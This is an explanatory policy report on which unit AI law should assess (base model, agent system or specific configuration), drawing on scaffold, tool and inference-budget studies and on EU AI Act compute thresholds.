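# Base model or deployed agent system: which one AI law should assess

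## What a base model, an agent system and a configuration are

An AI agent is a program that uses a trained AI model to carry out a task over many steps, acting on files, websites or other software. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines agents as working "with little to no human oversight". For example, a programmer types a request to a coding agent, which reads the code, edits it, runs the tests and tries again if they fail.

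A company makes an agent by adding software, tools, settings and safety controls to a model. It may not have trained the model itself, and it can keep changing these additions after training ends. This complicates any law that requires someone to assess AI for dangers. The EU's AI Act sets different duties for companies that supply models and companies that supply systems, as Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) note in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*. But much of what an agent can do may come from parts added after the assessment, so legislators have to specify what each duty applies to and which later changes should require reassessment.

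### One coding agent, layer by layer

Take Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, whose inner workings Bolin (2026), an engineer at the company, describes in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*.

The lowest layer of an AI system is the model's weights, the numbers set during training. The weights and the architecture, which is the fixed plan of calculations that uses them, together determine how the model responds to a given text. Only the developer controls the weights while it keeps them on its own servers. If it publishes them, as the makers of open-weight models do, anyone with suitable hardware can download a copy and alter it.

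After the main training run, the developer trains the model further so that it follows instructions, writes tool requests in the right format and refuses certain requests. This post-training changes the weights, so its effects are stored in the same file as everything else the model learned. Machine-learning researchers often use "base model" only for the model before post-training. Here the term means the model after its developer's own post-training, because agents run on that version.

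Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains that a base model takes text in, puts text out and stops. It has no memory from one call to the next, and if it outputs a request to run a command, another program has to run it. Nearly everything built on top of the model can change while its weights stay the same.

The part closest to the model is the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before whatever the user types. Several parties can contribute to it. Codex runs partly on the user's computer and partly on OpenAI's servers. The server controls the system message, which has the highest priority, while the software on the user's computer supplies further instructions, which the user can replace by editing a settings file. A single line can affect an agent's performance. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic, which makes the rival agent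 Claude Code, added an instruction to keep the text between tool calls to 25 words or fewer. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published that month, the instruction made the coding worse in combination with other prompt changes. The company removed it four days after adding it.

The scaffold is the software that runs the model in a loop, manages its context and memory, and passes its actions to tools. Codex's scaffold assembles a prompt from the instructions, the list of tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. The scaffold executes any tool call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This can repeat hundreds of times before the model returns a final message. The company that sells the agent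 normally writes the scaffold, but Codex's is open source, so users can rewrite it. They can also connect it to any other service that accepts requests in the same format, so they can change the model without changing the scaffold.

Many engineers call the scaffold a "harness", and usage hasn't settled. Hugging Face uses "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions the model works from, and "harness" for the program that drives the model. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) instead uses "scaffolding" for what engineers assemble before the first prompt and "harness" for what runs afterwards. Neither distinction matters much for legal purposes, so "scaffold" here means all of these parts.

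Scaffolds vary enormously in size. For *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) read the source code of eleven agents (a circulated snapshot in the case of Claude Code) and mapped each onto the same seven subsystems: the loop, the connection to the model, tools, memory, safety and permissions, coordination of sub-agents, and user extensions. The research agent mini-SWE-agent is at the small end, with roughly 100 lines of code. Its scores on a standard coding benchmark are in the same range as those of programs a thousand times its size, but the scores are self-reported and come from different models at different dates, so they can't show which design is better.

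Tools are the actions a scaffold can perform on the model's behalf. Codex comes with a planning tool and a shell tool, which runs commands on the user's computer. OpenAI's servers provide web search. Users can add more tools through MCP servers, which are outside programs that offer tools over a common protocol and can change their list of tools mid-conversation. So the makers of the agent, the operator of the model, the user and the third parties who run MCP servers all have some control over what the agent can do. The number of tools is a poor guide to what an agent can do. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) compares five coding agents with 4 to 34 default tools, but mini-SWE-agent has only a command line, and Rombaut's *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) finds that this one tool covers all four categories in its taxonomy.

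An agent's memory can be short-term or long-term. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a Codex conversation passes a set length, the scaffold replaces the history with a shorter version. Some scaffolds also keep notes outside the model between sessions and add them back to the prompt when relevant. The scaffold's maker usually decides how this memory works, and a mistake can look to the user like a worse model. From March 26 to April 10, 2026, a bug in Claude Code discarded the model's earlier reasoning on every turn after a session had been idle for over an hour, and users complained of forgetfulness and repetition.

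The inference budget is the amount of computation, text, time or number of attempts that the agent gets when someone uses it. Inference means running a trained model to produce outputs, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term inference-time scaling for improving a system by giving it more computation at that stage. Attempts are the easiest part to quantify. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. An agent that solves a task 20% of the time on one try would solve it about 89% of the time given ten, provided that something can pick out the try that worked. The operator of the model decides which settings exist, the seller of the product picks a default, and the user can often override it, though most don't. When Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort from high to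 medium on March 4, most users stayed on medium despite notices about the setting.

Permissions determine which requested actions the scaffold will carry out. In Codex, they cover the folders the agent may write to, its access to the network and when it must stop to ask. The user or the user's employer sets them. They limit the agent less than they seem to. The Codex sandbox, which restricts access to the rest of the computer, applies only to Codex's own shell tool, and tools from MCP servers must enforce their own safeguards. Codex also gives the model a tool for requesting wider access during a session, as Rombaut points out, so an agent may finish a task with more permissions than it had at the start.

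Some safeguards, such as refusals that the developer trained into the model, are in the weights. Others, such as filters that screen prompts or answers, are separate programs. Whoever runs the model usually controls these filters and can tighten them or switch them off without retraining the model. Someone who downloads open weights gets the trained refusals but can run the model without a filter.

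### Model, system, configuration

The base model is the weights and architecture as the developer leaves them. An AI system, or product, is a model plus the interface and other components through which people get or use it. Claude Code and ChatGPT are both systems. A configuration is narrower than a system. It is one specified combination of weights, scaffold, tools, inference budget, permissions and safeguards, including their settings.

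Anthropic's troubles with Claude Code in the spring of 2026 illustrate why "system" and "configuration" need to be separate words. Claude Code was one product throughout, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the three changes that caused the trouble left the underlying weights alone. Yet on April 1, for example, a user who had kept the new default effort and returned after a long break was running a different configuration from a colleague who had set the effort to high and worked without stopping. The changes affected different users at different times, and Anthropic at first struggled to tell the complaints from ordinary feedback. Its own tests did not initially reproduce the problem.

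A test result belongs to a configuration, whatever name is on the label. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, is blunt about this: to evaluate an agent is to evaluate "the harness and the model working together". Much the same holds for tests of a bare model, since the tester still has to choose a prompt, a budget and a number of attempts. (Testers also speak of an "evaluation harness", the software that hands out the tasks and grades the answers. That is a different thing from the agent's scaffold.)

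### Where the model stops

Sun and colleagues found few agreed definitions of "AI model" and "AI system". They screened 896 academic papers, kept 37, and manually reviewed more than 80 documents from governments, standards bodies and other organisations. They found 83 definitions of "AI system" and its near-synonyms and 43 of "AI model" and its near-synonyms. The definitions of a model often described it only as part of a system. The search of academic papers covered only English, so other legal traditions may have better definitions. The AI Act defines a *general-purpose* AI model but, as the conference abstract of *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* notes, not an AI model in general.

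Most of the official wording comes from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation whose AI principles many governments have borrowed from. Sun and colleagues identify five senses of "model" in a single 2024 OECD memorandum, including a component of a system, a representation of the world and a mapping from inputs to outputs. The OECD had less need for a single definition because its text is not binding and the memorandum expressly leaves liability aside. EU legislators then based legal duties on much the same vocabulary.

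The definitions that Sun and colleagues propose are short. An AI model is a set of trained parameters (the weights) and their architecture. An AI system is one or more models plus an interface to the outside world and whatever else connects the parts. To find out whether some item belongs to the model, one checks whether it is a component of the system and whether it consists of trained parameters. Architecture is the exception: it counts as part of the model because the parameters can't compute anything without it. For the items that people argue about, the test comes out like this:

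| Item | Trained parameters? | Where it falls |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning adapter, such as LoRA (a small set of extra weights attached to a frozen model) | Yes | Model |
| Retrieval database (documents that the system looks up as it runs) | No, it holds data | System, if it is built into the product |
| System prompt | No, it is text | Outside the model |
| User's prompt | No, it is text | Outside both, as an input |
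| Filter that follows hand-written rules | No | System |
| Filter produced by training | Yes | Unclear |

The test is unclear for the last row. Sun and colleagues say in their tables that a trained filter may be part of the model, but when discussing EU law they call output filters system-level components, without that exception. Another of their rules could settle the question. They suggest that trained parts make up one model when they work together on a single inference and cannot do it alone. A trained filter works alone, so it looks more like a second, smaller model inside the same system.

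On this account, an agent with memory and tools is a system. Sun and colleagues leave open whether the tools themselves are part of the system, which is a significant gap for an agent whose tools come from three or four different parties.

The boundary is useful because an official could apply it by looking at how a product is built, without measuring what the product can do. The drawback is that a change's effects don't count. Adding a tiny adapter changes the model, but adding a new scaffold does not, however much more the agent can then do. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they set out to define a model and do not claim to say when a change is large enough to make a new one.

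### What the unit is for

The unit a law assesses determines what gets tested, who owes the duty, and when a change creates a new object that must be tested again. If the unit's boundaries are vague, Sun and colleagues expect duties to fall on the wrong company, on two companies at once, or on nobody.

Courts have already had to choose between assessing the model and assessing the system built on it. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, of producing obscene material for profit. They had built the app on another company's language model and argued that the model could already produce sexual content. The court looked at what they had added, including altered system prompts and their setup of the safety constraints, and held them responsible. Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company, reached a US settlement that restricted access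 to its database of faceprints but did not restrict its recognition algorithm, while European regulators objected to the whole pipeline, starting with the collection of photographs. That difference came more from privacy law than from any theory of models and systems, but the business Clearview could still do depended on which part was restricted.

A regulator also cannot rely on the industry's labels. OpenAI switched from a "Model Card" for GPT-3 to a "System Card" for GPT-4, and Anthropic made the same switch with Claude 3.7. Google DeepMind still used "Model Card" for Gemini 3 Pro, even though the document describes product-level safety filtering.

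A legal duty to assess AI can attach to any of four units. If it attaches to the base model, the model's developer has to assess the weights, whatever products later run on them. If it attaches to the product, the supplier of a finished AI system has to assess that system for its intended uses. If it attaches to a tested configuration, an assessment covers one specified combination of parts and settings and no longer applies if that combination changes. If it attaches to the developer, the company has to manage the risks of everything it builds and runs, including models it has not released.

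## How much capability is added after training

The choice between these units depends partly on how much of what an agent can do is already in the weights when training ends, and how much people add afterwards.

It helps to write an agent's score on some set of tasks as a function:

score = f(W, S, T, B)

Here W is the weights, S the scaffold, T the tools and B the inference budget. Fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of data, replaces W with slightly different weights. A full version would include permissions and safeguards, but they mostly limit what an agent does. A tester has to choose values for W, S, T and B, so a test score gives the function's value at one point.

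This matters because the four don't seem to contribute independently. Most of the evidence suggests that a better scaffold or a bigger budget helps some models more than others, so a regulator probably can't rely on testing the model once in a plain setup and adding a fixed allowance for later improvements.

### The compute-equivalent gain

Gains from different techniques are hard to compare because a ten-point gain on a maths benchmark isn't the same amount of progress as a ten-point gain on a general-knowledge quiz. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues converted such gains into a common unit, training compute.

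The compute-equivalent gain compares an enhancement with extra training compute. If a model trained with compute C is enhanced, and an unenhanced model would have needed an estimated compute C′ to match its new performance, the gain is C′/C. A gain of 5 means that the technique helped as much, on that benchmark, as training with five times the compute. The definition assumes that both training runs use their compute as efficiently as possible.

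Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own. They worked from published results, which often allowed only a lower bound. Toolformer, for example, is a model with 6.7 billion parameters that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and three other tools. It then beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on benchmarks of factual knowledge, maths and questions about dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain was more than 20. The survey covers five kinds of enhancement:

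| Kind | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each use, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer | Over 20 on three types of benchmark | About 0.1% | The same |
| Prompting | Asking the model to think step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| Scaffolding | LATS, an early agent | Over 10 on a programming benchmark | None | About 80 times |
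| Choosing among solutions | A second model rates 100 candidate answers | Over 26 on a maths benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Better data | A small model learns from a larger one's explanations | About 10 on a range of benchmarks | About 2.5% | The same |

Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and the fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training compute.

Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model with 4×10^24 FLOP (a count of arithmetic operations). That is 40% of the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, above which the Act presumes that a model belongs in its systemic-risk class. Fine-tuning that uses 1% as much compute as the original training raises the total to only 4.04×10^24 FLOP. If the fine-tuning brings a gain of 5, the model now performs like one trained with 2×10^25 FLOP, which is twice the threshold. A new scaffold with the same gain wouldn't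 add any training compute.

The example favors the enhancement, because more training compute tends to improve performance across tasks, whereas a calculator helps with arithmetic. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, had a gain of over 3,900 at following instructions and none on many standard language benchmarks. Davidson and colleagues also leave open how far gains add up when someone combines several techniques, so two gains of 5 don't necessarily make 25. The models in the survey are also old and weak by the standards of 2026, so the survey is better evidence that measuring training compute can miss large improvements than of how large those improvements are today.

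### One model, two scores

A more recent example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games in which an agent has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. The agent's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with human players. In September 2026 ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, published its results for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship model. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best score on the semi-private set of games was 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness.

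In the Standard harness, the model keeps the notes it chose to write down from one move to the next. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and shortens long conversations by compaction, much as Codex does.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why this mattered for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each turn. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages, and the model no longer had a record of what it had done. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and switched on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens (the word fragments a model writes).

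Astra's full results show how the scaffold interacts with another setting, the amount of reasoning the model does before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The choice of reasoning effort changes the score by 45 points in the Standard harness but by only about three in the Provider Adapter, so testing it in just one harness would give the wrong idea of its effect in the other. The Provider Adapter also scored better and cost less. Depending on the effort, a full test cost about $17,000 to $23,000 with the Provider Adapter and $26,000 to $50,000 with the Standard harness. On the combinations of game and effort that both harnesses solved, the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens.

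Which score a law should use depends on what the law is assessing. ARC Prize defends the Standard harness because it gives every company's models the same minimal interface, which makes comparisons fair, and argues that a future general intelligence should be able to cope with it. OpenAI replies, in effect, that nobody uses its models that way, since it trains them to rely on their earlier reasoning and keeps both settings on in ChatGPT and Codex. A law that compares models with one another could reasonably use the Standard harness, but one concerned with what the public can do with a product should use a score closer to the 99.9%.

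People also confuse gains from the model with gains from the scaffold. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article from the technology news site TNW, traces a widely repeated comparison in which Astra scored 99.9% and Sol 7.8%. Sol's figure came from the Standard harness, so the comparison also credited the new model with the effect of the new scaffold. TNW had made the same comparison in its launch coverage.

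In a third setup, called PRO-LONG, Astra could write and run code, and it built a maze solver, a combat solver and a program to predict patrol movements. ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because the human players had neither a code interpreter nor a notepad. The effect may not be limited to OpenAI's models. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that score for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.16% on the official leaderboard. Strands Agents makes the harness used and ran the test itself, so its figure deserves much less weight than ARC Prize's.

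### When a different scaffold changes little

ARC-AGI-3 may be an extreme case. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) gives a broader view, from 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks. Two of the benchmarks allowed a comparison, using the same models, between a general-purpose scaffold and one that researchers had built for the task. The specialised scaffold did better in 9 of 12 comparisons on reproducing published research and 11 of 12 on fixing real software bugs. The general-purpose scaffold was cheaper in 20 of the 24 comparisons.

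On a third benchmark, which tests web browsing, Claude models did better with a specialised scaffold called BrowserUse, while OpenAI's models did better with another called SeeAct. An official who chose either as the standard scaffold for ranking models would therefore favour one company's models.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) uses a larger set of results from the same leaderboard, with 54 models and 13 scaffolds, to estimate how reliably each benchmark ranks models alone and pairs of a model and a scaffold. Reliability runs from 0 to 1 and is the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between the things being ranked. It was between 0.935 and 0.994 for model-scaffold pairs, and between 0.148 and 0.841 for models alone, depending on the benchmark.

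More test questions won't fix this. With an unlimited number of tasks, the reliability of a model ranking on one benchmark would approach

V(model) / [V(model) + V(match) / n]

where V(model) is the variance between models, V(match) is the variance that comes from some models suiting some scaffolds better, and n is the number of scaffolds. If the two variances are equal, a tester with one scaffold can never get above 0.5, however many tasks there are. With four scaffolds the limit is 0.8. In the actual data, unlimited tasks would have added at most about 0.10. The estimates are rough, though, because most of the benchmarks had only two or three scaffolds. When Hardy and colleagues measured how far two scaffolds agree on the ranking of models, the lowest figure was 0.151, with an interval from 0.004 to 0.577.

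Scaffolds can change how models rank, but a company's expensive commercial scaffold may not get much more out of a model than a simple one does. METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Sceptics had suggested that METR's plain research scaffolds understate time horizons. METR checked this in *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) by running Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex on the same tasks.

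Neither Claude Code nor Codex did significantly better than METR's own scaffolds. METR recalculated the comparison on many random resamples of the results. Claude Code beat ReAct, a simple loop of acting and looking at the result, in 50.7% of the samples, or about half. Codex beat METR's other scaffold, Triframe, in only 14.5%, though that difference wasn't statistically significant either. Earlier, less thorough tests with Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max hadn't shown major improvements either.

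This result calls for some caution. METR's tasks run without a human, whereas companies build these products for a user who checks in. GPT-5 in Codex, for example, would finish a run by offering to do more for a user who didn't exist. METR also thinks its adapted versions of the two products could do moderately better with some extra prompting. Still, this was a fairly direct test for these two models, and it gave a null result.

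METR's finding is compatible with the 37-point gap on ARC-AGI-3 because METR compared scaffolds that could all handle long tasks, while one of the ARC-AGI-3 harnesses discarded something the model had learned in training to depend on. It seems likely that replacing one competent scaffold with another makes little difference, at least on general software tasks, while fixing a scaffold that hinders the model can make a large one. An assessor can't always tell whether a scaffold is hindering the model. OpenAI has better access to its own models than any regulator does, and it was still puzzled by Sol's scores until its staff examined some of the attempts.

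### What a larger budget adds

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has tried a wide range of inference budgets, mostly on hacking tasks. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported tests it ran with the security firm Irregular. Each attempt could use up to 50 million tokens, far more than testers usually allow. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling raised it by about the same amount, though older models levelled off sooner.

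A run at the full 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Testing is expensive because testers run many tasks many times, which someone trying to break into one particular system doesn't need to do.

The token cap has a large effect on headline figures. In July, AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported time horizons for hacking tasks at an 80% success rate, which is stricter than METR's 50%. Raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 for the strongest models, and from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours for another recent model. Progress also appeared faster at the higher cap, with a trend about 60% steeper across the past year's models.

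AISI's explanation is that longer tasks need more tokens. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour's task, and billions on a week's work. A fixed token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are often the ones that worry regulators. One of AISI's simulated networks, The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours to attack from start to finish. No model completed the attack with fewer than 30 million tokens.

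AISI knows that its usual cap of 2.5 million is low. It explained in May that without the cap, success rates on its narrower tasks are too high for it to calculate a time horizon. The low cap keeps the figures comparable between models but makes them poor estimates of what an attacker could get.

It is less clear whether performance levels off somewhere above 100 million tokens. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found no plateau for seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on a corporate network and an industrial control system. In April, AISI reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was still improving at the 100-million-token limit. But another AISI study, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), found that a newer version of Mythos Preview leveled off within that limit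 on The Last Ones, after completing most of the attack.

The same study is the best evidence on what happens outside hacking. It ran six models on five other benchmarks, all in one simple scaffold, and compared the usual published budget with a much larger one:

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
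| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Budgets matter in software even though the two gains there are small. Testers already allow large budgets on those benchmarks, so most of the benefit comes before the comparison starts. When AISI started from 1 million tokens instead, going to 10 million raised software scores by about 25%. On HealthBench, however, more than 600 times the usual budget produced almost no gain. AISI suspects that extra computation helps where an agent can check its own work, by running code or trying out an exploit, and does little where feedback is weak.

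The large gains need some discounting because the evaluation included only twelve FrontierMath problems and the gain varied widely between models. The agents could also submit up to 999 answers per attempt and received credit for the best one. In half of the runs, the software marked each answer right or wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with that feedback and 8.3 without it. An agent attacking a server usually gets such feedback, but one answering a scientist's question does not.

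Other studies found less benefit from large budgets. Kapoor and colleagues compared lower and higher reasoning effort in 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, and the higher setting gave equal or worse results in 21 of them. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested ten models and found that performance plateaued as runs got longer. Parallel attempts also gave disappointing results, because the agents were bad at recognising which of their answers was correct.

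*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) reports a milder limit. Four agent systems kept improving on all four of its benchmarks as their budgets grew from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, but with diminishing returns. The study measures quality with Elo ratings, as in chess. Repeatedly starting over gains 400 points for every tenfold increase in tokens. At the largest budgets, every system was gaining less than that from a single long run, so past a certain length, extra tokens are better used on new attempts.

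Whether extra spending helps also depends on the purpose of the task. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), offensive security agents did better on the Cybench benchmark with larger budgets. On a defensive benchmark, Claude Opus 4.8 got the top score even though some other agents spent more. A large budget also doesn't make a weak model strong. On the chip-design tasks in *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), GPT-6 Astra averaged 0.75 with 11.2 million tokens per task, while the open-weight model GLM-5.3 averaged 0.48 with three times as many.

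### Do the gains shrink as models improve?

If scaffolds mainly make up for things that models can't do, they should matter less with each generation of models. Some clearly have. In 2023, asking a model to think step by step was an enhancement users added to the prompt. OpenAI now trains its models to reason privately before they answer, so this ability is now built into the weights. METR's null results and the respectable scores of mini-SWE-agent, a tiny scaffold, are consistent with this trend.

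The ARC-AGI-3 results are harder to interpret. Retained reasoning and compaction nearly tripled Sol's score but multiplied Astra's by only about 1.6 at maximum effort, from 62.7% to 98.6%. Astra's score could not have tripled, because scores can't exceed 100%. As a share of the gap to a perfect score, the gain was larger for Astra (96%) than for Sol (29%). The two tests used different games and slightly different software, so neither comparison establishes a trend.

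The gains from larger budgets seem to be growing. McFadyen and colleagues found that later models solved a larger share of tasks on all six benchmarks where they could compare generations, and on three of them the improvement was significantly concentrated on the harder tasks. AISI likewise found that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones, though they did worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite. Davidson and colleagues similarly noticed in 2023 that many enhancements only work once a model is large enough to use them.

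The two patterns may reflect different kinds of additions. Scaffolding that guides a model's reasoning seems to lose its value as models learn to reason that way unprompted, while a better model can do more with resources such as memory, tools and tokens. This is an inference from scattered comparisons, however. AISI said in March that it couldn't precisely separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's, and McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used only one scaffold. A direct test would run several scaffolds, unchanged, on each new generation of a model. Without such a test, a regulator who wanted to add a fixed allowance to a test score would have to guess its size. For hacking tasks, an allowance based on last year's models would probably be too small.

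## Attaching duties to the model

Chapter V of the EU's AI Act attaches duties to the model. These duties fall on whoever develops a general-purpose AI model and supplies it in the EU. The EU therefore has to decide which models need testing before anyone has built many of the scaffolds and tools that will affect what those models can do.

### Which models the Act covers

Article 3(63) of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into many kinds of downstream system. The definition applies whether the developer offers the model as a download or as an online service. It leaves out models that a developer uses only for research, development or prototyping before bringing them to market.

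Generality is hard to measure, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a simpler test. A model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Developers typically use about that much computation to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. The test is only indicative. A model that took 10^24 FLOP to train doesn't count if it can only transcribe speech, while an unusually general model counts even if its training took less than 10^23 FLOP.

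For many language models, training compute is roughly 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. One of the Commission's examples has 600 million parameters and 36 trillion training tokens, which comes to 1.3×10^23 FLOP and puts it above the 10^23 FLOP threshold. Another has more parameters, 3.8 billion, but falls below the threshold at about 7.5×10^22 FLOP because it was trained on only 3.3 trillion tokens.

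The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. It is somewhat unclear whether the 2025 text is still current, because Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update from July 30, dates the guidelines to July 18, 2026 in one place and April 28, 2026 in another. The Commission's own publication page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), gives July 18, 2025. Mayer Brown describes the same 10^23 criterion as the 2025 text, so its July date probably has the wrong year rather than indicating a revision.

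Providers of general-purpose models must document them, inform the companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Safety duties apply only to a smaller class, general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of these models must also evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

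### Two ways into the systemic-risk class

A model belongs to the systemic-risk class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning it matches or exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this once training has taken more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

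The EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that a model poses systemic risk, so a model trained with less compute could also enter the systemic-risk class automatically. The European Commission, however, says in its answers to frequently asked questions that it doesn't expect providers of models below the threshold to notify it or meet the safety duties unless it has designated their model.

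When deciding whether to designate a model, the Commission has to consider the seven criteria in Annex XIII. Prighter's *Annex XIII* lists the first four as the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the training compute, and the kinds of input and output the model handles. The fifth covers test results, autonomy, scalability and the tools the model has access to. The last two concern reach. They are the model's impact on the EU market, which the annex presumes once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access, and the number of registered end users.

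It is odd to list tools as a property of a model, since they depend on the scaffold around it. The annex doesn't specify whether tools connected by a third party count. Still, the Commission's FAQ describes autonomy and tool use as potentially "decisive" in designation. Designation under a law that nominally classifies models can therefore depend partly on what people build around them.

The standard for high-impact capabilities also moves, because it depends on the most advanced models of the day, and the Commission expects it to rise. A developer whose model passes 10^25 FLOP in 2026 could therefore argue that the model is well behind the frontier, even if it can do more harm than any model on sale when the Act passed in 2024. The class covers the leading models at a given moment, so it may leave out some dangerous ones.

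### Why safeguards don't change the class

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. Under *Article 52*, the provider can argue in the notification that its model is an exception and presents no systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of proof, and the safety duties continue while the Commission decides. If the Commission accepts the arguments, those duties end, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

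The provider can use benchmark results to argue that its model is weaker than the compute figure suggests. The Commission advises it to describe the architecture, the data, and the expected tool use and context length as well. But the provider can't argue that filters, trained refusals or restricted access make a capable model safe, because section 2.3.3 of the guidelines rules out both existing and planned mitigations as grounds for leaving the class. The Commission reasons that the model still poses the risk, which the provider must keep assessing and mitigating. The provider can use the safeguards to help show that it is meeting that duty.

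It would be circular to exempt a model because it has a good filter, since the provider would then have no duty under these rules to maintain the filter and could switch it off. President Biden's 2023 Executive Order 14110, which President Trump has since revoked, likewise covered dangerous models even if developers supplied them with technical safeguards, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI.

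It can be hard to tell a safeguard from a missing ability. A developer that leaves virology papers out of the training data has arguably made a less capable model rather than added a safeguard to a capable one. But this omission probably wouldn't remove a frontier model from the class, because the Commission compares the model's capabilities with those of the most advanced models, and a gap in one field might not change that comparison much.

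### What counts as training compute

*Recital 111*, one of the explanatory passages before the Act's articles, counts computation meant to improve the model "prior to deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning". Annex A.1 of the guidelines gives a general rule, which is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, and then some exceptions:

| Computation | Does it count? |
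|---|---|
| Any training that updates the model's weights | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic training data, including examples the developer discards | Yes |
| Training other weights that the developer merges into the model or starts from | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that anyone can access | No |
| Training the larger "parent" model in distillation, where a smaller model learns from a larger one | No |
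| Training auxiliary models, such as reward models that score answers during training | No |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | No |
| Experiments that only teach the staff something | No |

The distillation rule can leave out most of the compute behind a model. Suppose a company trains a parent model with a trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, which takes about 1.2×10^26 FLOP. It then trains a model with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 1.8×10^24 FLOP. Of those tokens, 200 billion are private text generated by the parent. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, so generating this text adds 4×10^23 FLOP. The smaller model's total is 2.2×10^24 FLOP, less than a quarter of the threshold. That total excludes the parent's own training, which took more than fifty times as much compute.

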